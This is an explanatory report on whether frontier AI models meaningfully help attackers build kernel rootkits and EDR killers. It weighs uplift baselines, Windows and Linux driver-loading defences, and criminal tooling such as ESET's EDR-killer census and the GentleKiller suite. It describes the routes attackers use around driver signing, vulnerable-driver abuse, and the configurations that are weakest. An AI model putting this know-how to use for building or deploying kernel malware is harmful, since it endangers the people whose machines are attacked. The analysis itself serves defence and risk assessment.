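# Do frontier AI models meaningfully help attackers write kernel-level malware?

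## What kernel malware is and what counts as uplift

Kernel-level malware is malicious software that runs inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, with the operating system's own privileges. The kernel controls the computer's memory, files, devices and running programs, so malware there can hide from security software or switch it off. It is also hard to write. Frontier AI models, the most capable available at a given time, have become good programmers, which raises the question of whether they make writing such malware much easier. The question became concrete with VoidLink, a rootkit framework that AI largely wrote. Answering it requires knowing exactly what the attacker is trying to build and what to compare the attacker's results with.

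### Kernel mode, user mode and drivers

A processor running Windows switches between two modes. Applications run in a restricted user mode, and the core of the operating system runs in a privileged kernel mode. According to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*, each application in user mode gets a private range of memory addresses, so it cannot alter another application's data or the operating system's, and a crash is limited to that application. All code in kernel mode shares one address space, so a faulty write can corrupt the operating system's data, and a crash brings down the whole machine. Linux has the same basic division.

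A driver is code that extends the operating system, often so that it can work with a piece of hardware. Some Windows drivers, such as printer drivers, run in user mode, as Microsoft's *Types of windows drivers* notes, but this section is about those that run in the kernel. On Linux, code loaded into the kernel is usually called a "module". Linux also has eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. Engineers built it for monitoring and networking, but attackers can abuse it. Cisco Talos' *Exploring malicious Windows drivers* explains that attackers either exploit flaws in legitimate drivers or write malicious drivers of their own.

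Kernel malware can hide files, processes and network connections because ordinary programs rely on the kernel to list them. Malicious code in the kernel can change the list before a program displays it, leaving a process running but missing from every list. *An In-Depth Look at Windows Kernel Threats*, a study by Magdy and Zohdy for the security company Trend Micro, describes the system as a stack in which each layer relies on the ones beneath it, so nothing above a layer is reliable once an attacker controls it.

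Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors a machine for signs of attack, has its own kernel drivers. These have no more privilege than a malicious driver, so kernel malware can interfere with the flow of events that EDR relies on or stop the product from working. Magdy and Zohdy add that security products tend to trust kernel drivers more than applications, and a malicious driver inherits that trust.

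The lack of isolation inside the kernel also creates risk for the attacker. A bug that would only close an application can, in a rootkit, crash the victim's computer and expose the operation. Magdy and Zohdy conclude that kernel rootkits require highly qualified developers and a lot of testing, and suit well-resourced espionage groups better than ordinary criminals. They call it irrational to use a rootkit where a simpler tool would do. Their data cover 2015 to 2022, before the AI cases, so this is a fair picture of the work without AI.

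### Rootkits, EDR killers and kernel exploits

Reports about AI and "kernel attacks" often run together three products that call for different skills.

A rootkit is malware that hides itself or other malware, and a kernel rootkit does this from kernel mode. To be useful, it has to stay hidden and keep the machine stable for as long as the attacker wants access.

An EDR killer disables security software just before the main attack, which is usually the encryption of a victim's files for ransom. It only has to work briefly. The security company ESET tracks almost 90 of these tools, and its *EDR killers explained* counts 54 that rely on a vulnerable-driver attack, also called "bring your own vulnerable driver" (BYOVD). The attacker installs a legitimate, signed driver with a known flaw and exploits the flaw to gain kernel privileges. The attacker's own program can stay in user mode because the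 legitimate driver does the privileged work. Other EDR killers are plain scripts, and a small but growing group works without kernel access. Some EDR killers are also rootkits, because a few criminals have built malicious kernel drivers to disable EDR, but ESET describes rootkits as largely rare in modern cybercrime. A model that helps someone write an EDR killer may therefore have done no kernel programming.

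An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or privileges. A kernel exploit gives the attacker kernel privileges, but developing whatever the attacker then runs is separate work. The most striking recent AI results are in exploit development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. According to OpenAI's own count, reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown.

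Those numbers are indirect evidence about kernel malware, because anyone who can write a kernel exploit understands much of what a rootkit author must understand. But they cover only ways into the kernel, and do not show whether the same model can produce a rootkit that stays hidden and does not crash the machine.

The thresholds at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards have a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists the cyber thresholds of six member firms as of January 2026. Anthropic's and Microsoft's thresholds refer to the development of complex malware. OpenAI's refer to exploits and end-to-end automated operations, so a model could in principle become very useful to rootkit authors without meeting either description.

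### Defining uplift

Suppose an attacker sets out to build a kernel rootkit that works on a particular system by a particular date. Uplift is the improvement in that attacker's prospects that is due to an AI model. In its basic form it is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

The attacker, task, deadline and all other tools are the same with and without the model. The condition about tools matters most, because an attacker without the model still has search engines, published code and malware for sale. A model that only repeats what a search would have found therefore provides no uplift.

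Researchers can measure uplift directly in a controlled trial, or uplift study. They give one group the model, leave a comparable group with existing resources such as search engines, and compare the results. In its safety framework, as excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon proposes to measure "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

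Uplift can also be measured in time or cost. Uplift in time is the time the attacker needs without the model minus the time needed with it, for a product of the same quality. Uplift in cost is the same subtraction in money, including hired help, purchased tools and the price of using the model. Both measures assume the attacker would succeed with or without the model. If the attacker would never have finished without it, there is no baseline to subtract from, and only uplift in the probability of success makes sense.

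One can also state uplift as a ratio, which can give a very different impression from a difference in percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 20% chance of writing a working rootkit and a 5% chance of getting it past the defences that control what loads into the kernel. If both steps have to succeed and the chances are independent, the overall chance is 1%. If a model raises the chance of writing the rootkit to 80% but doesn't help with the second step, the overall chance rises to 4%, which is a fourfold increase, or three percentage points. Even if the model made writing the rootkit certain, the overall chance would be 5%.

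A high score on writing malware may not lead to many more successful attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make this argument using phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal from people or break into their accounts. Language models write such emails well, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what limited attackers. They acknowledge other explanations, such as slow adoption, and their figures are now old. Their point about bottlenecks still applies to kernel malware, where writing the code is one of several obstacles.

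The opposite error is also possible, because a model can help attackers do more harm without raising their chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates expected yearly harm from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. It distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (a better chance of success) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended victims). An attacker who makes ten times as many attempts at the same success rate can expect ten times as many successes.

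### No AI at all, or every model except this one

"Without the model" can mean that the attacker has no AI at all, or that the attacker has everything currently available except this one model. People who disagree about uplift are sometimes just using different baselines.

Murray and colleagues use the no-AI baseline, a world where attackers have no AI or have AI too weak to solve even the easiest task in the benchmarks the study relies on. In their models, the best AI systems of the time gave attackers uplift over that baseline in seven of nine attack scenarios. None of the nine is about kernel malware, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. OpenAI applies a similar test in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) when deciding which risks to track. A risk must be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not cause the same harm, at that scale or cost,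 with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.

The same framework also covers the other baseline, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider this risk when they judge whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. If another developer releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

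Estimates of uplift can vary widely with the baseline, as a hypothetical case shows. A hundred programmers with some security experience each get a month to build a working kernel rootkit. Without AI, 10 succeed. With the models already on the market, 58 succeed. When they also have a new model, 60 succeed.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
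| No AI at all | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Every model except this one | 58% | 60% | 2 points |

The new model's developer can truthfully call its contribution negligible even though AI as a whole has made attackers six times as numerous. The model may still be highly capable, and had it come out first, it might have accounted for most of the 50 points. If five companies release equally capable models, each can find that its own adds almost nothing to the other four, and no company's assessment measures their combined effect. OpenAI says its condition that it stay more protective than its competitor is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

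For a decision about one release, the relevant comparison is with other models, provided that attackers can actually get the help they want from them. To judge whether AI has changed the threat, the right baseline is no AI. Writers' terms don't reliably show which baseline they mean. Murray and colleagues use "marginal risk" for what AI as a whole adds, whereas OpenAI uses the same words to introduce its passage on other developers' models. Amazon's "publicly available research or tools" could mean either baseline, depending on whether a rival's chatbot counts as a tool.

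### Novices, skilled developers and the word "meaningful"

Uplift also depends on the user's skill. For novices, the natural measure is how much a model raises their probability of building a kernel rootkit at all. Skilled developers would succeed anyway, so the model mainly saves them time or money. A study that gave experts a generous deadline and counted only successes could therefore report no uplift even if the model had halved their working hours. Measuring completion time would work poorly for novices because few of them would finish a rootkit.

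The Frontier Model Forum finds that AI companies' frameworks mostly address the lowering of barriers for low-skilled attackers. They generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though the Forum accepts that these groups may be capable of the greatest harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its top level includes a model that enables a well-resourced expert to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. The focus on novices is a poor fit for kernel malware because most thresholds leave out the people whom Magdy and Zohdy describe as its natural users. Novices also don't necessarily gain more from AI than experts do. Murray and colleagues found no uniform pattern across their scenarios, with AI sometimes adding more for weak attackers and sometimes for strong ones.

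The last term to define is "meaningfully". Companies set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but the Forum concedes that nobody has settled what these words require, so each developer uses its own judgement. For kernel malware, "meaningfully" could be defined in at least three ways.

Uplift could be meaningful because it lets more people build the malware. Lukošiūtė and Swanda call this a broadened attacker base, and it could matter even if the newcomers built only familiar malware. How much a model must help to provide meaningful uplift depends on what they want to do. Someone who only needs to disable security software can already use an EDR killer, a type of tool that ESET says offers "kernel-level impact with minimal development effort". A model changes little for that person unless it is more useful than an EDR killer.

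Uplift could instead mean speed. If a competent team can do in a week what used to take three months, the number of attackers stays the same, but each can produce more variants, replace a rootkit soon after defenders learn to detect it, and build rootkits for targets that were not worth the effort before.

On the most demanding reading, a model provides uplift only if it helps attackers build malware beyond what experts already build. OpenAI's framework similarly distinguishes High capabilities, which significantly increase existing kinds of risk, from Critical ones, which create a new kind with no ready precedent. A model that assembled a rootkit from published techniques in an afternoon would not meet the most demanding standard, although it might easily meet the other two.

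## What stands between an attacker and the kernel

Writing a rootkit is only part of the work of using one. An attacker also has to gain administrator rights on the target machine, get the kernel to load the code, keep it stable across versions of the operating system, keep it hidden, and test it. Some of this work requires rare expertise and some takes a lot of labour, and a coding model could plausibly help with both. But on a well-defended machine, the kernel only loads code with a trusted digital signature, which an attacker can't get through programming skill alone.

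### Administrator rights and kernel code

Operating systems don't let ordinary users load code into the kernel. An attacker first needs administrator rights on Windows or the equivalent, root access, on Linux. Attackers usually get these rights through a stolen password, a badly configured machine, or an exploit. A clumsy attempt can alert defenders before a rootkit is in place to hide it.

A model that can find and exploit flaws might help an attacker a lot in gaining administrator rights. However, most serious attacks need those rights, with or without a rootkit, so this help isn't specific to kernel malware. Microsoft also designs its kernel defences on the assumption that some attackers will gain them. *The Windows Driver Policy*, Microsoft's reference page on the rules for loading drivers, explains that Windows protects the policy from malicious software already running as an administrator.

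The attacker then has to write the code, which is difficult partly because it involves reverse engineering, or working out how a program behaves from its compiled form. Many of Windows's internal interfaces are undocumented, and rootkits often depend on them. Magdy and Zohdy argue that this secrecy has favoured attackers, who have the time to explore undocumented parts of the system, while security companies mostly keep to the documented ones. Some criminals do this kind of research. Leaked chats from the ransomware group Conti show that its members probed the firmware of an Intel component that sits below the operating system.

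Linux's source code is public, so a programmer or a model can read exactly how a given kernel handles files or processes. A model's help should therefore be more reliable on Linux than on the undocumented parts of Windows. On both systems, the obstacle at this step is knowledge, and a mistake can crash the whole machine. Much of that knowledge is in documentation, textbooks and published code that a model may have learned from.

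### Getting Windows to load a driver

Before the 64-bit edition of Windows Vista, anyone who could compile a driver could load it. As a result, according to Magdy and Zohdy, rootkits were common, crashes were frequent, and nobody could trace a faulty driver to its author. Microsoft then made driver signing mandatory on 64-bit Windows.

To sign a driver digitally, the signer computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and uses a secret private key to turn it into a signature. The matching public key lets anyone check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file, but it can't produce a new signature. Windows loads a driver only if the signature traces back to an authority that Microsoft trusts, so even if a model wrote a flawless driver, the attacker would still need someone with a trusted key to sign it.

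A driver's signature shows who vouched for it but doesn't show that the driver is safe. Vulnerable-driver attacks are possible because a legitimate driver with a flaw still has a valid signature. To counter them, Microsoft maintains the vulnerable-driver blocklist, which Windows uses to block certain drivers even though they are signed. It has been on by default on all devices since Windows 11 version 22H2. Microsoft doesn't guarantee that the list covers every driver with weaknesses, because it weighs the security risk against the harm of blocking a driver, which can stop hardware or software from working and, in rare cases, crash the machine. The blocklist also can't cover flaws that nobody has reported.

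Hypervisor-protected code integrity (HVCI), which Windows calls "memory integrity", protects the signature check itself. If the check runs inside the kernel, an attacker who gets in through a flawed driver can disable it and then load unsigned code. HVCI uses the processor's virtualisation features to run the check in a separate environment that the kernel cannot alter. Magdy and Zohdy credit this design with eliminating some of the attacks that relied on switching off the check. HVCI doesn't repair flawed drivers, so Windows also needs the blocklist.

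For years many machines ran without HVCI. Magdy and Zohdy attributed this to its hardware requirements, its effect on performance and its incompatibility with older software. According to Help Net Security's *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026* (2026), Windows updates now turn HVCI on for devices that Windows classes as ready, but leave it off where a user or administrator has already disabled it.

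### Microsoft's 2026 driver-signing policy

Until 2026, Windows trusted many drivers that Microsoft had never examined. Under a scheme from the early 2000s called "cross-signing", outside certificate authorities gave driver makers certificates that Windows accepted. The authorities vetted applicants with varying care, and nobody checked the drivers for security or compatibility. Driver makers also had to guard their own private keys, and thieves stole some of those keys. Microsoft ended the scheme in 2021 and all the certificates have since expired, but Windows went on accepting drivers signed with them in some circumstances.

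Microsoft announced the end of that trust in *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026). Since the April 2026 update, the default policy for Windows 11 (versions 24H2, 25H2 and 26H1) and Windows Server 2025 has allowed only drivers that have passed the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program (WHCP), Microsoft's certification scheme, and a limited number of widely used older drivers on an allow list.

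A publisher that wants to get a driver through WHCP registers with Microsoft using an "extended validation" certificate, which requires proof of identity. The publisher then runs Microsoft's compatibility tests and submits the results with the driver. Microsoft scans the driver for malware and, if it passes, signs it with a key that never leaves Microsoft's control. An attacker who steals a manufacturer's old signing key therefore gains much less than before.

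Windows first runs the policy in an evaluation mode, recording the drivers it would have blocked but still loading them. It starts enforcing the policy only after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on a server) with no such driver. If one appears, the count starts again, so a computer that regularly uses an old driver outside the allow list may never enforce the policy. Companies that need private drivers can permit them on their own machines if they control the keys those machines trust at startup.

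The policy closes off one source of signatures but leaves open another that attackers have already abused. Magdy and Zohdy describe a campaign from 2021 in which attackers submitted malicious drivers to WHCP and Microsoft signed them. In December 2022 Microsoft revoked several developer accounts after certified drivers turned up in attacks, including ransomware attacks. Sellers on underground forums also claimed to supply code-signing certificates under a company name of the buyer's choice for $15,000, usable for between a week and a year. At least on machines that enforce the new policy, someone with such a certificate still has to get the driver through Microsoft's checks. A model might help them write a plausible application in the name of a fake company, but it can't supply the identity documents or make Microsoft sign the driver.

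### What attackers did after signing became mandatory

Magdy and Zohdy's collection of more than 60 Windows threats is the best record of how attackers responded to these defences. The threats were found in real attacks between April 2015 and October 2022, and each had at least one component that ran in the kernel or below it. Most of the changes described above came later, so the collection can't show how attackers responded to them.

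Magdy and Zohdy conclude that mandatory signing made rootkits more expensive and left fewer attackers able to use them. ZeroAccess, a widespread piece of criminal malware, moved from kernel mode to user mode when the requirement arrived. Those who stayed in the kernel took one of three routes:

| Route | Share of threats | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the signing requirement | 48% | A flawed signed driver, an older system, or a way to disable the check |
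| Satisfy the requirement | 29% | A stolen or purchased certificate |
| Start before the check does | 23% | Malware in the startup process or the firmware |

The most common route didn't require attackers to get a signature of their own. That matters for AI because it means the signature is an absolute obstacle only to loading their own driver on a machine that enforces the rules, not to getting kernel privileges. Magdy and Zohdy expected this route to grow until HVCI became common. ESET later counted many EDR killers that use vulnerable drivers, which fits that forecast.

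Starting before the check was the least common route because it took the most skill. Secure Boot, a firmware feature that verifies each startup component before it runs, blocked many of the simpler attacks of this kind. Some attackers then targeted the firmware itself. Each new defence tended to push attackers to whichever layer was least protected.

Espionage malware made up 43% of the threats, ransomware 16%, and cryptocurrency miners 9%. So signing requirements never limited kernel access to governments, although governments and their contractors had more of the money and patience needed to get it.

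The order of the three routes is probably more informative than the exact percentages, because the data are not a random sample of attacks. Magdy and Zohdy collected noteworthy threats that security companies had made public, so the best-hidden rootkits would be missing. The number of public reports in their data rose from 4 in 2015 to 20 in 2022, but some of the increase could come from researchers looking harder.

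### Loading a module on Linux

On Linux, whoever builds the kernel, usually the distributor, decides which signing keys it trusts, whereas Microsoft signs drivers for everyone on Windows. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility* describes a restrictive setting, which loads only modules with a valid signature from a key the kernel trusts, and a permissive one, which also loads unsigned modules but marks the kernel as "tainted", leaving a trace for an administrator to find. It also warns builders to destroy the private key or store it somewhere safe, because malware that finds it could sign its own modules.

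Secure Boot and lockdown mode make this protection harder to get around. Secure Boot ensures that the machine starts with a kernel its owner trusts. Lockdown, part of Linux since version 5.4, is meant to stop even root from modifying that kernel while it runs. According to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, it allows only validly signed modules to load, unless another integrity system has verified the file. It also restricts eBPF and blocks direct access to kernel memory. The signing rule applies to defenders' software too. Red Hat's *Lockdown* includes a log message from a case where lockdown stopped a security product from loading an untrusted module.

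These defences work only where they are switched on. According to the manual page, lockdown starts automatically on common processors when a machine boots with Secure Boot, but Gentoo Wiki's *Kernel Lockdown* notes that the Gentoo distribution enables neither of lockdown's two modes by default. On a Linux machine with permissive signing and no lockdown, an attacker with root can load an unsigned module, and the remaining obstacles are mostly knowledge and labour. If AI makes kernel malware easier to produce, the effect will most likely appear first on such machines.

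### Keeping it stable, hidden and tested

A rootkit that works on one computer may crash the next, because kernels change between versions and rootkits often rely on details that aren't guaranteed to stay the same. The Linux kernel documentation tells people who build several kernels with one signing key to make sure that a module made for one can't load into another. An attacker with many targets may therefore need many builds. Magdy and Zohdy write that on Windows, a method of getting past the signing rules may work only on some versions or make the system unstable.

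Even a legitimate driver can fail when the system around it changes. In December 2026 Microsoft confirmed that an old driver left behind by disc-burning software was preventing some Windows 11 computers from starting. KBY Technologies' *PxHlpa64.sys Windows 11 Boot Loop* reports that the fault appears when virtualisation-based security is on, and that Microsoft linked it to updates released since late October. The site interprets this to mean that Windows had tolerated the driver until then. An update could similarly expose a rootkit by causing the computer to fail at startup.

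Microsoft is trying to reduce the amount of outside code in the kernel, partly to prevent such crashes. Mynavi News' *Windows 11のクラッシュを減らす、Microsoftがメーカー製ドライバーへの依存縮小へ* (2026) reports that thousands of companies supply Windows drivers and that tens of thousands of driver families are in use. Microsoft has urged these companies to use its standard drivers or move their own to user mode where they can. In November 2026 it also released a platform that lets security products depend less on kernel components, as Microsoft's *What's next* announced. As outside drivers become less common, attackers should eventually have fewer flawed ones to abuse.

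Driver makers have documentation and Microsoft's test kit, and they still ship drivers that crash. A rootkit author relies on behaviour that is less well documented and can't ask Microsoft for help. But most of the extra work is comparing kernel versions, adjusting code, rebuilding it and trying again. Coding models are well suited to this, as long as someone gives them the right kernels.

Staying hidden is harder to achieve through labour alone, because defenders respond. Along with mandatory signing, Microsoft introduced stronger kernel patch protection (PatchGuard), which guards important kernel structures against tampering and made a class of older rootkit techniques unusable. Windows also lets antivirus products start their drivers before other third-party drivers, so that they can catch known malicious ones. A model trained on old rootkits and tutorials may reproduce methods that current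 versions of Windows detect. If one of those methods tampers with a protected structure, Windows deliberately crashes the system.

A rootkit also has to evade EDR products, whose makers change them without publishing the details. Once a security company has a sample, it can send a detection for it to all its customers, so one careless infection may expose the rootkit on every other machine it has infected. A model can suggest ways to make a rootkit less conspicuous and can rewrite one that defenders have caught. But it can't determine from the code alone whether a particular product will detect the rootkit, so the attacker has to test it.

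An attacker can test a rootkit in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, where crashes are easy to recover from. An AI agent could install a build, read the crash report, fix the fault and repeat, which would save many hours. To rehearse an attack, the attacker also has to find out which operating system version, settings and security products the target uses and reproduce them. Otherwise, the rootkit gets its first proper test on the victim's computer. Some security products also send suspicious files to their makers, so a test can expose the rootkit before the attacker has used it.

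### Where a coding model could help

The table below shows how much one would expect a model to help with each step, based on the obstacles alone and before looking at any results. It assumes the model is good at programming and the attacker can get it to cooperate. "Much" means the model could remove most of a step's difficulty, and "a little" means something else would still hold the attacker back.

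If these expectations are right, AI-built kernel malware will appear first on Linux machines that don't enforce signing, attackers on Windows will keep using other companies' drivers, and the code will improve faster than its ability to stay hidden. The table would understate how much models help if inexperienced people began using them to produce rootkits that evaded good EDR for months, and overstate it if models still wrote modules that crashed on every kernel except the one they were tested on.

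| Step | Main obstacle | Cost of a mistake | Expected help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain administrator rights | Knowledge, and access to the target | Defenders notice early | A little; more if the model can find and exploit flaws |
| Write code that works in the kernel | Knowledge | The machine crashes | Much, especially on Linux |
| Load an attacker's own driver on Windows | A trusted signature | Windows blocks the driver, or Microsoft revokes the publisher's account | Not at all with the signature |
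| Use a vulnerable driver on Windows | Finding a flawed driver that Windows will still load | Windows blocks the driver, or the machine crashes | A little, since ready-made tools exist |
| Load a module on Linux with enforced signing | A trusted signature | The kernel rejects the module | Not at all with the signature |
| Load a module on Linux without enforced signing | None beyond root access | The kernel marks itself as tainted | Little needed |
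| Keep it stable across versions | Labour | The machine crashes or won't start | Much |
| Keep it hidden | Knowledge that goes out of date | Defenders detect it everywhere | A little |
| Test it against the target's defences | Labour, equipment and information about the target | The fault appears on the victim's machine, or a security company gets a sample | A little; much with crash testing alone |

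## What attackers can already get without AI

Few attackers need to do all of those steps from scratch. They can adapt published rootkit code, get a tool that other criminals already use, or build their own if they have the staff and the time. An AI model provides uplift only if it offers something these options don't, or offers the same thing faster or more cheaply.

### Published rootkits

Rootkits have been around for decades. *SeqShield* (2026), a study of how to detect them by their behaviour, traces the term to Unix-like systems in the early 1990s, when it meant a kit for keeping and hiding unauthorised root access. In 2005 Sony BMG caused a scandal by selling music CDs that secretly installed a rootkit on customers' computers as copy protection. Today anyone can download the source code of several Linux kernel rootkits, and even very capable attackers do.

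UNC3886 is an espionage group that investigators at Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, suspect of links to China. *Cloaked and Covert* (Boonyakarn, Chew and colleagues, 2024) describes intrusions in which the group exploited four flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about. A group with those resources could presumably have written its own rootkit, but it used Reptile, a published Linux rootkit with a kernel module at its core, and usually installed it as soon as it got into a machine.

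The group modified Reptile by renaming its components, automating its installation and adding encrypted communications. Some of the changes are based on a version from before March 2020, so Boonyakarn and colleagues think the group may have been developing or using its own copy for some time. A later Trend Micro profile still lists Reptile among the group's tools. Without AI, attackers like these already have a working rootkit and programmers who can adapt it. A model might save those programmers time, but it wouldn't give them anything they lack.

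Published code leaves some work undone, mostly in getting one rootkit to run on many different kernels. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) compares how earlier Linux malware dealt with this. Krasue carried seven prebuilt rootkits and worked only on the kernel versions they covered, while Drovorub carried one. Diamorphine has to be compiled on the victim's machine, which fails if the machine lacks the necessary programming tools. VoidLink instead has the attacker's server build a module for each victim. A novice who downloads Diamorphine may get no further than an error message, and a model that could explain and fix the error would provide real uplift.

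### ESET's census of EDR killers

Ransomware gangs mostly want something simpler than a rootkit. ESET's *A deep dive into EDR killers* (March 2026) covers almost 90 EDR killers, 54 of which abuse a total of 35 vulnerable drivers. Another seven are scripts that misuse Windows's own administrative commands, and 15 are anti-rootkits or other freely available programs. ESET gives no separate count for the rest, though it also describes a few rootkits and some tools that need no driver.

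Anti-rootkits are legitimate programs from the years when rootkits were common. They needed high privileges and their own kernel drivers to find and remove rootkits. Attackers now use them to shut down security products, often through a graphical interface, so someone with very little technical ability can use a kernel driver that professionals wrote to remove malware.

ESET knows of no public proof of concept (code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw) for 24 of the 54 vulnerable-driver tools. It believes their developers wrote most of each tool from scratch and took only the part that exploits the driver from elsewhere. The other 30 presumably have a public proof of concept. Attackers who start from public code typically change its messages, the list of products it attacks or the programming language, and leave the part that exploits the driver alone. Only that part takes deep technical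 knowledge to change. Coding models are very good at translating programs between languages, but the need to translate code never kept people from using these tools.

The numbers have grown since March. In its report on the first half of the year, ESET (2026) counts more than 100 tools, over 60 of which use vulnerable drivers. Some of the increase may come from closer tracking. The count also includes only tools that ESET has detected, mainly in ransomware attacks, so it is better evidence of what ordinary criminals can get than of what spies have.

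### Who builds the tools and who buys them

Many ransomware operators rent their services to affiliates. The operators write the program that encrypts the victim's files, run the website that publishes stolen data and often negotiate the ransom. The affiliates break into companies and carry out the attacks, usually paying the operators 5% to 20% of the ransom. ESET found that affiliates normally have to find their own EDR killers, so a gang with many affiliates tends to use many different ones.

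Most attackers take public demonstration code and modify it slightly. Others buy a finished product on underground markets, where advertised prices range from hundreds to thousands of dollars. Rival gangs use the same products. ESET saw affiliates of Qilin, Akira and the Gentlemen using one of them, and saw it once in an attack by RansomHouse.

Another commercial product comes with a true kernel rootkit, ABYSSWORKER, which its makers signed with certificates stolen from Chinese companies. Buyers get kernel code that is already signed, although machines that enforce Microsoft's 2026 driver policy should no longer accept it.

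Some gangs work without affiliates and develop tools in-house. Embargo substantially reworked a public EDR killer, adding encryption and changing how the program ran, but later switched to a different public tool and barely changed it. The group seems to have been able to do the work but decided it wasn't worth the effort. Warlock has abused at least nine drivers, including some with no public exploit code that ESET knows of. It has brought dozens of EDR killers to a single intrusion and tried them until one worked. ESET suspects that AI helped write one of Warlock's latest tools.

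If ready-made tools are this easy to get, inexperienced criminals should have little reason to build their own with AI, and research on cybercrime forums suggests that they mostly don't. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected almost 98,000 forum threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Those who benefited were mostly already skilled and used AI for routine programming, such as checking for errors.

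Hughes and colleagues later added a smaller sample that runs to July 2026, but most of their evidence predates this year's models. They also set out to study the cybercrime underground rather than organised crime groups or governments. Their work therefore provides good evidence about people who buy EDR killers but little about people who write rootkits.

### GentleKiller, a suite supplied to affiliates

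The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang that appeared in late 2025, makes attacks even easier for its affiliates by giving them EDR killers. ESET had previously seen only one other ransomware franchise do this, the now-defunct RansomHub. The Gentlemen also lets affiliates keep 90% of each ransom, and it was among the five most active gangs in the first quarter of 2026. *Killing me gently* (ESET, 2026) describes a collection of EDR killers built around GentleKiller, the gang's own framework, along with three outside tools. ESET had suspected since February that the gang's operators maintained the collection, and a leak of the gang's internal data in May confirmed it.

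GentleKiller has at least eight variants. They share a template, but each abuses a different driver, and some of those drivers are malicious. Together, the variants target more than 400 processes. ESET used AI to help match these processes to 48 security products, so the matches may contain small errors. The template lets the operators add a new driver with little work. When outsiders published new demonstration code, the gang had it working in GentleKiller within days.

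The gang also disguises its tools as well-known software. It can do this to a finished program without the source code, so it can maintain tools it didn't write, including one that ESET had previously thought only Warlock used. An affiliate therefore doesn't have to write kernel code, research drivers or pay up front. ESET says the arrangement "materially lowers the entry barrier".

GentleKiller may not show what attackers can do without AI. Sophos' *Gold Sherwood*, a profile of the gang, reports that the leaked chats suggest affiliates may have used AI, particularly the Chinese model DeepSeek, though it is unclear what for. ESET also warns that no forensic test reliably distinguishes AI-written code from human-written code. Any list of criminal tools from 2026 may therefore include some made with AI's help, and treating the whole list as a no-AI baseline would understate AI's contribution.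 But the trade in EDR killers doesn't depend on AI. ESET was already writing about Embargo's in 2024 and RansomHub's in 2025.

### Tools that never enter the kernel

Kernel access helps an attacker only as far as it improves on the next-best option. Some EDR killers leave the security product running but block its connection to its maker's servers, or make it freeze. They don't need a signed or vulnerable driver, and they can't crash the machine through a mistake in kernel code. ESET reports that ransomware gangs began using public versions of these tools within days.

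If a free program that runs without kernel access could stop security software from interfering for the ten minutes a ransomware affiliate needs, the affiliate would gain very little from a model that could write a perfect kernel driver. But most EDR killers do use the kernel, so attackers evidently still find kernel access useful.

Spies have more reason to want a real kernel rootkit, because they need to stay hidden for months, but even they have alternatives. UNC3886 also used Medusa, a published rootkit that works in user mode and, unlike Reptile, records the passwords people type when they log in. Boonyakarn and colleagues think the group was testing Medusa as an alternative to Reptile, but Reptile remained its usual first choice. The group also installed two other backdoors, which couldn't hide themselves, on a few machines. Boonyakarn and colleagues suggest that it gave up on them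 because their regular internet traffic would have looked suspicious coming from a server. Better kernel malware would still be useful to this kind of attacker.

### Three attackers and three headlines

How much a model helps depends on the attacker, as this example of three attackers with invented numbers shows. The first wants to disable a company's security software and can buy a tool that does it. The second is a novice who wants to build a custom rootkit. The third is a skilled developer who also wants a custom rootkit and would normally need six months to build one. Each tries with and without the same model.

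| Attacker | Success without the model | Success with it | Time per attempt | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of an EDR killer | 40% | 42% | Unchanged | "AI barely helps ransomware gangs" |
| Novice building a rootkit | 1% | 5% | Unchanged | "AI makes beginners five times as likely to build a rootkit" |
| Skilled developer building a rootkit | 60% | 65% | Falls from six months to one | "AI cuts rootkit development from months to weeks" |

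All three headlines are accurate, and each would mislead someone who took it as the answer for attackers in general.

The buyer gains two percentage points because the purchased tool already does the difficult part. Most of the buyer's failures have other causes that the model doesn't fix, such as defenders noticing the break-in early.

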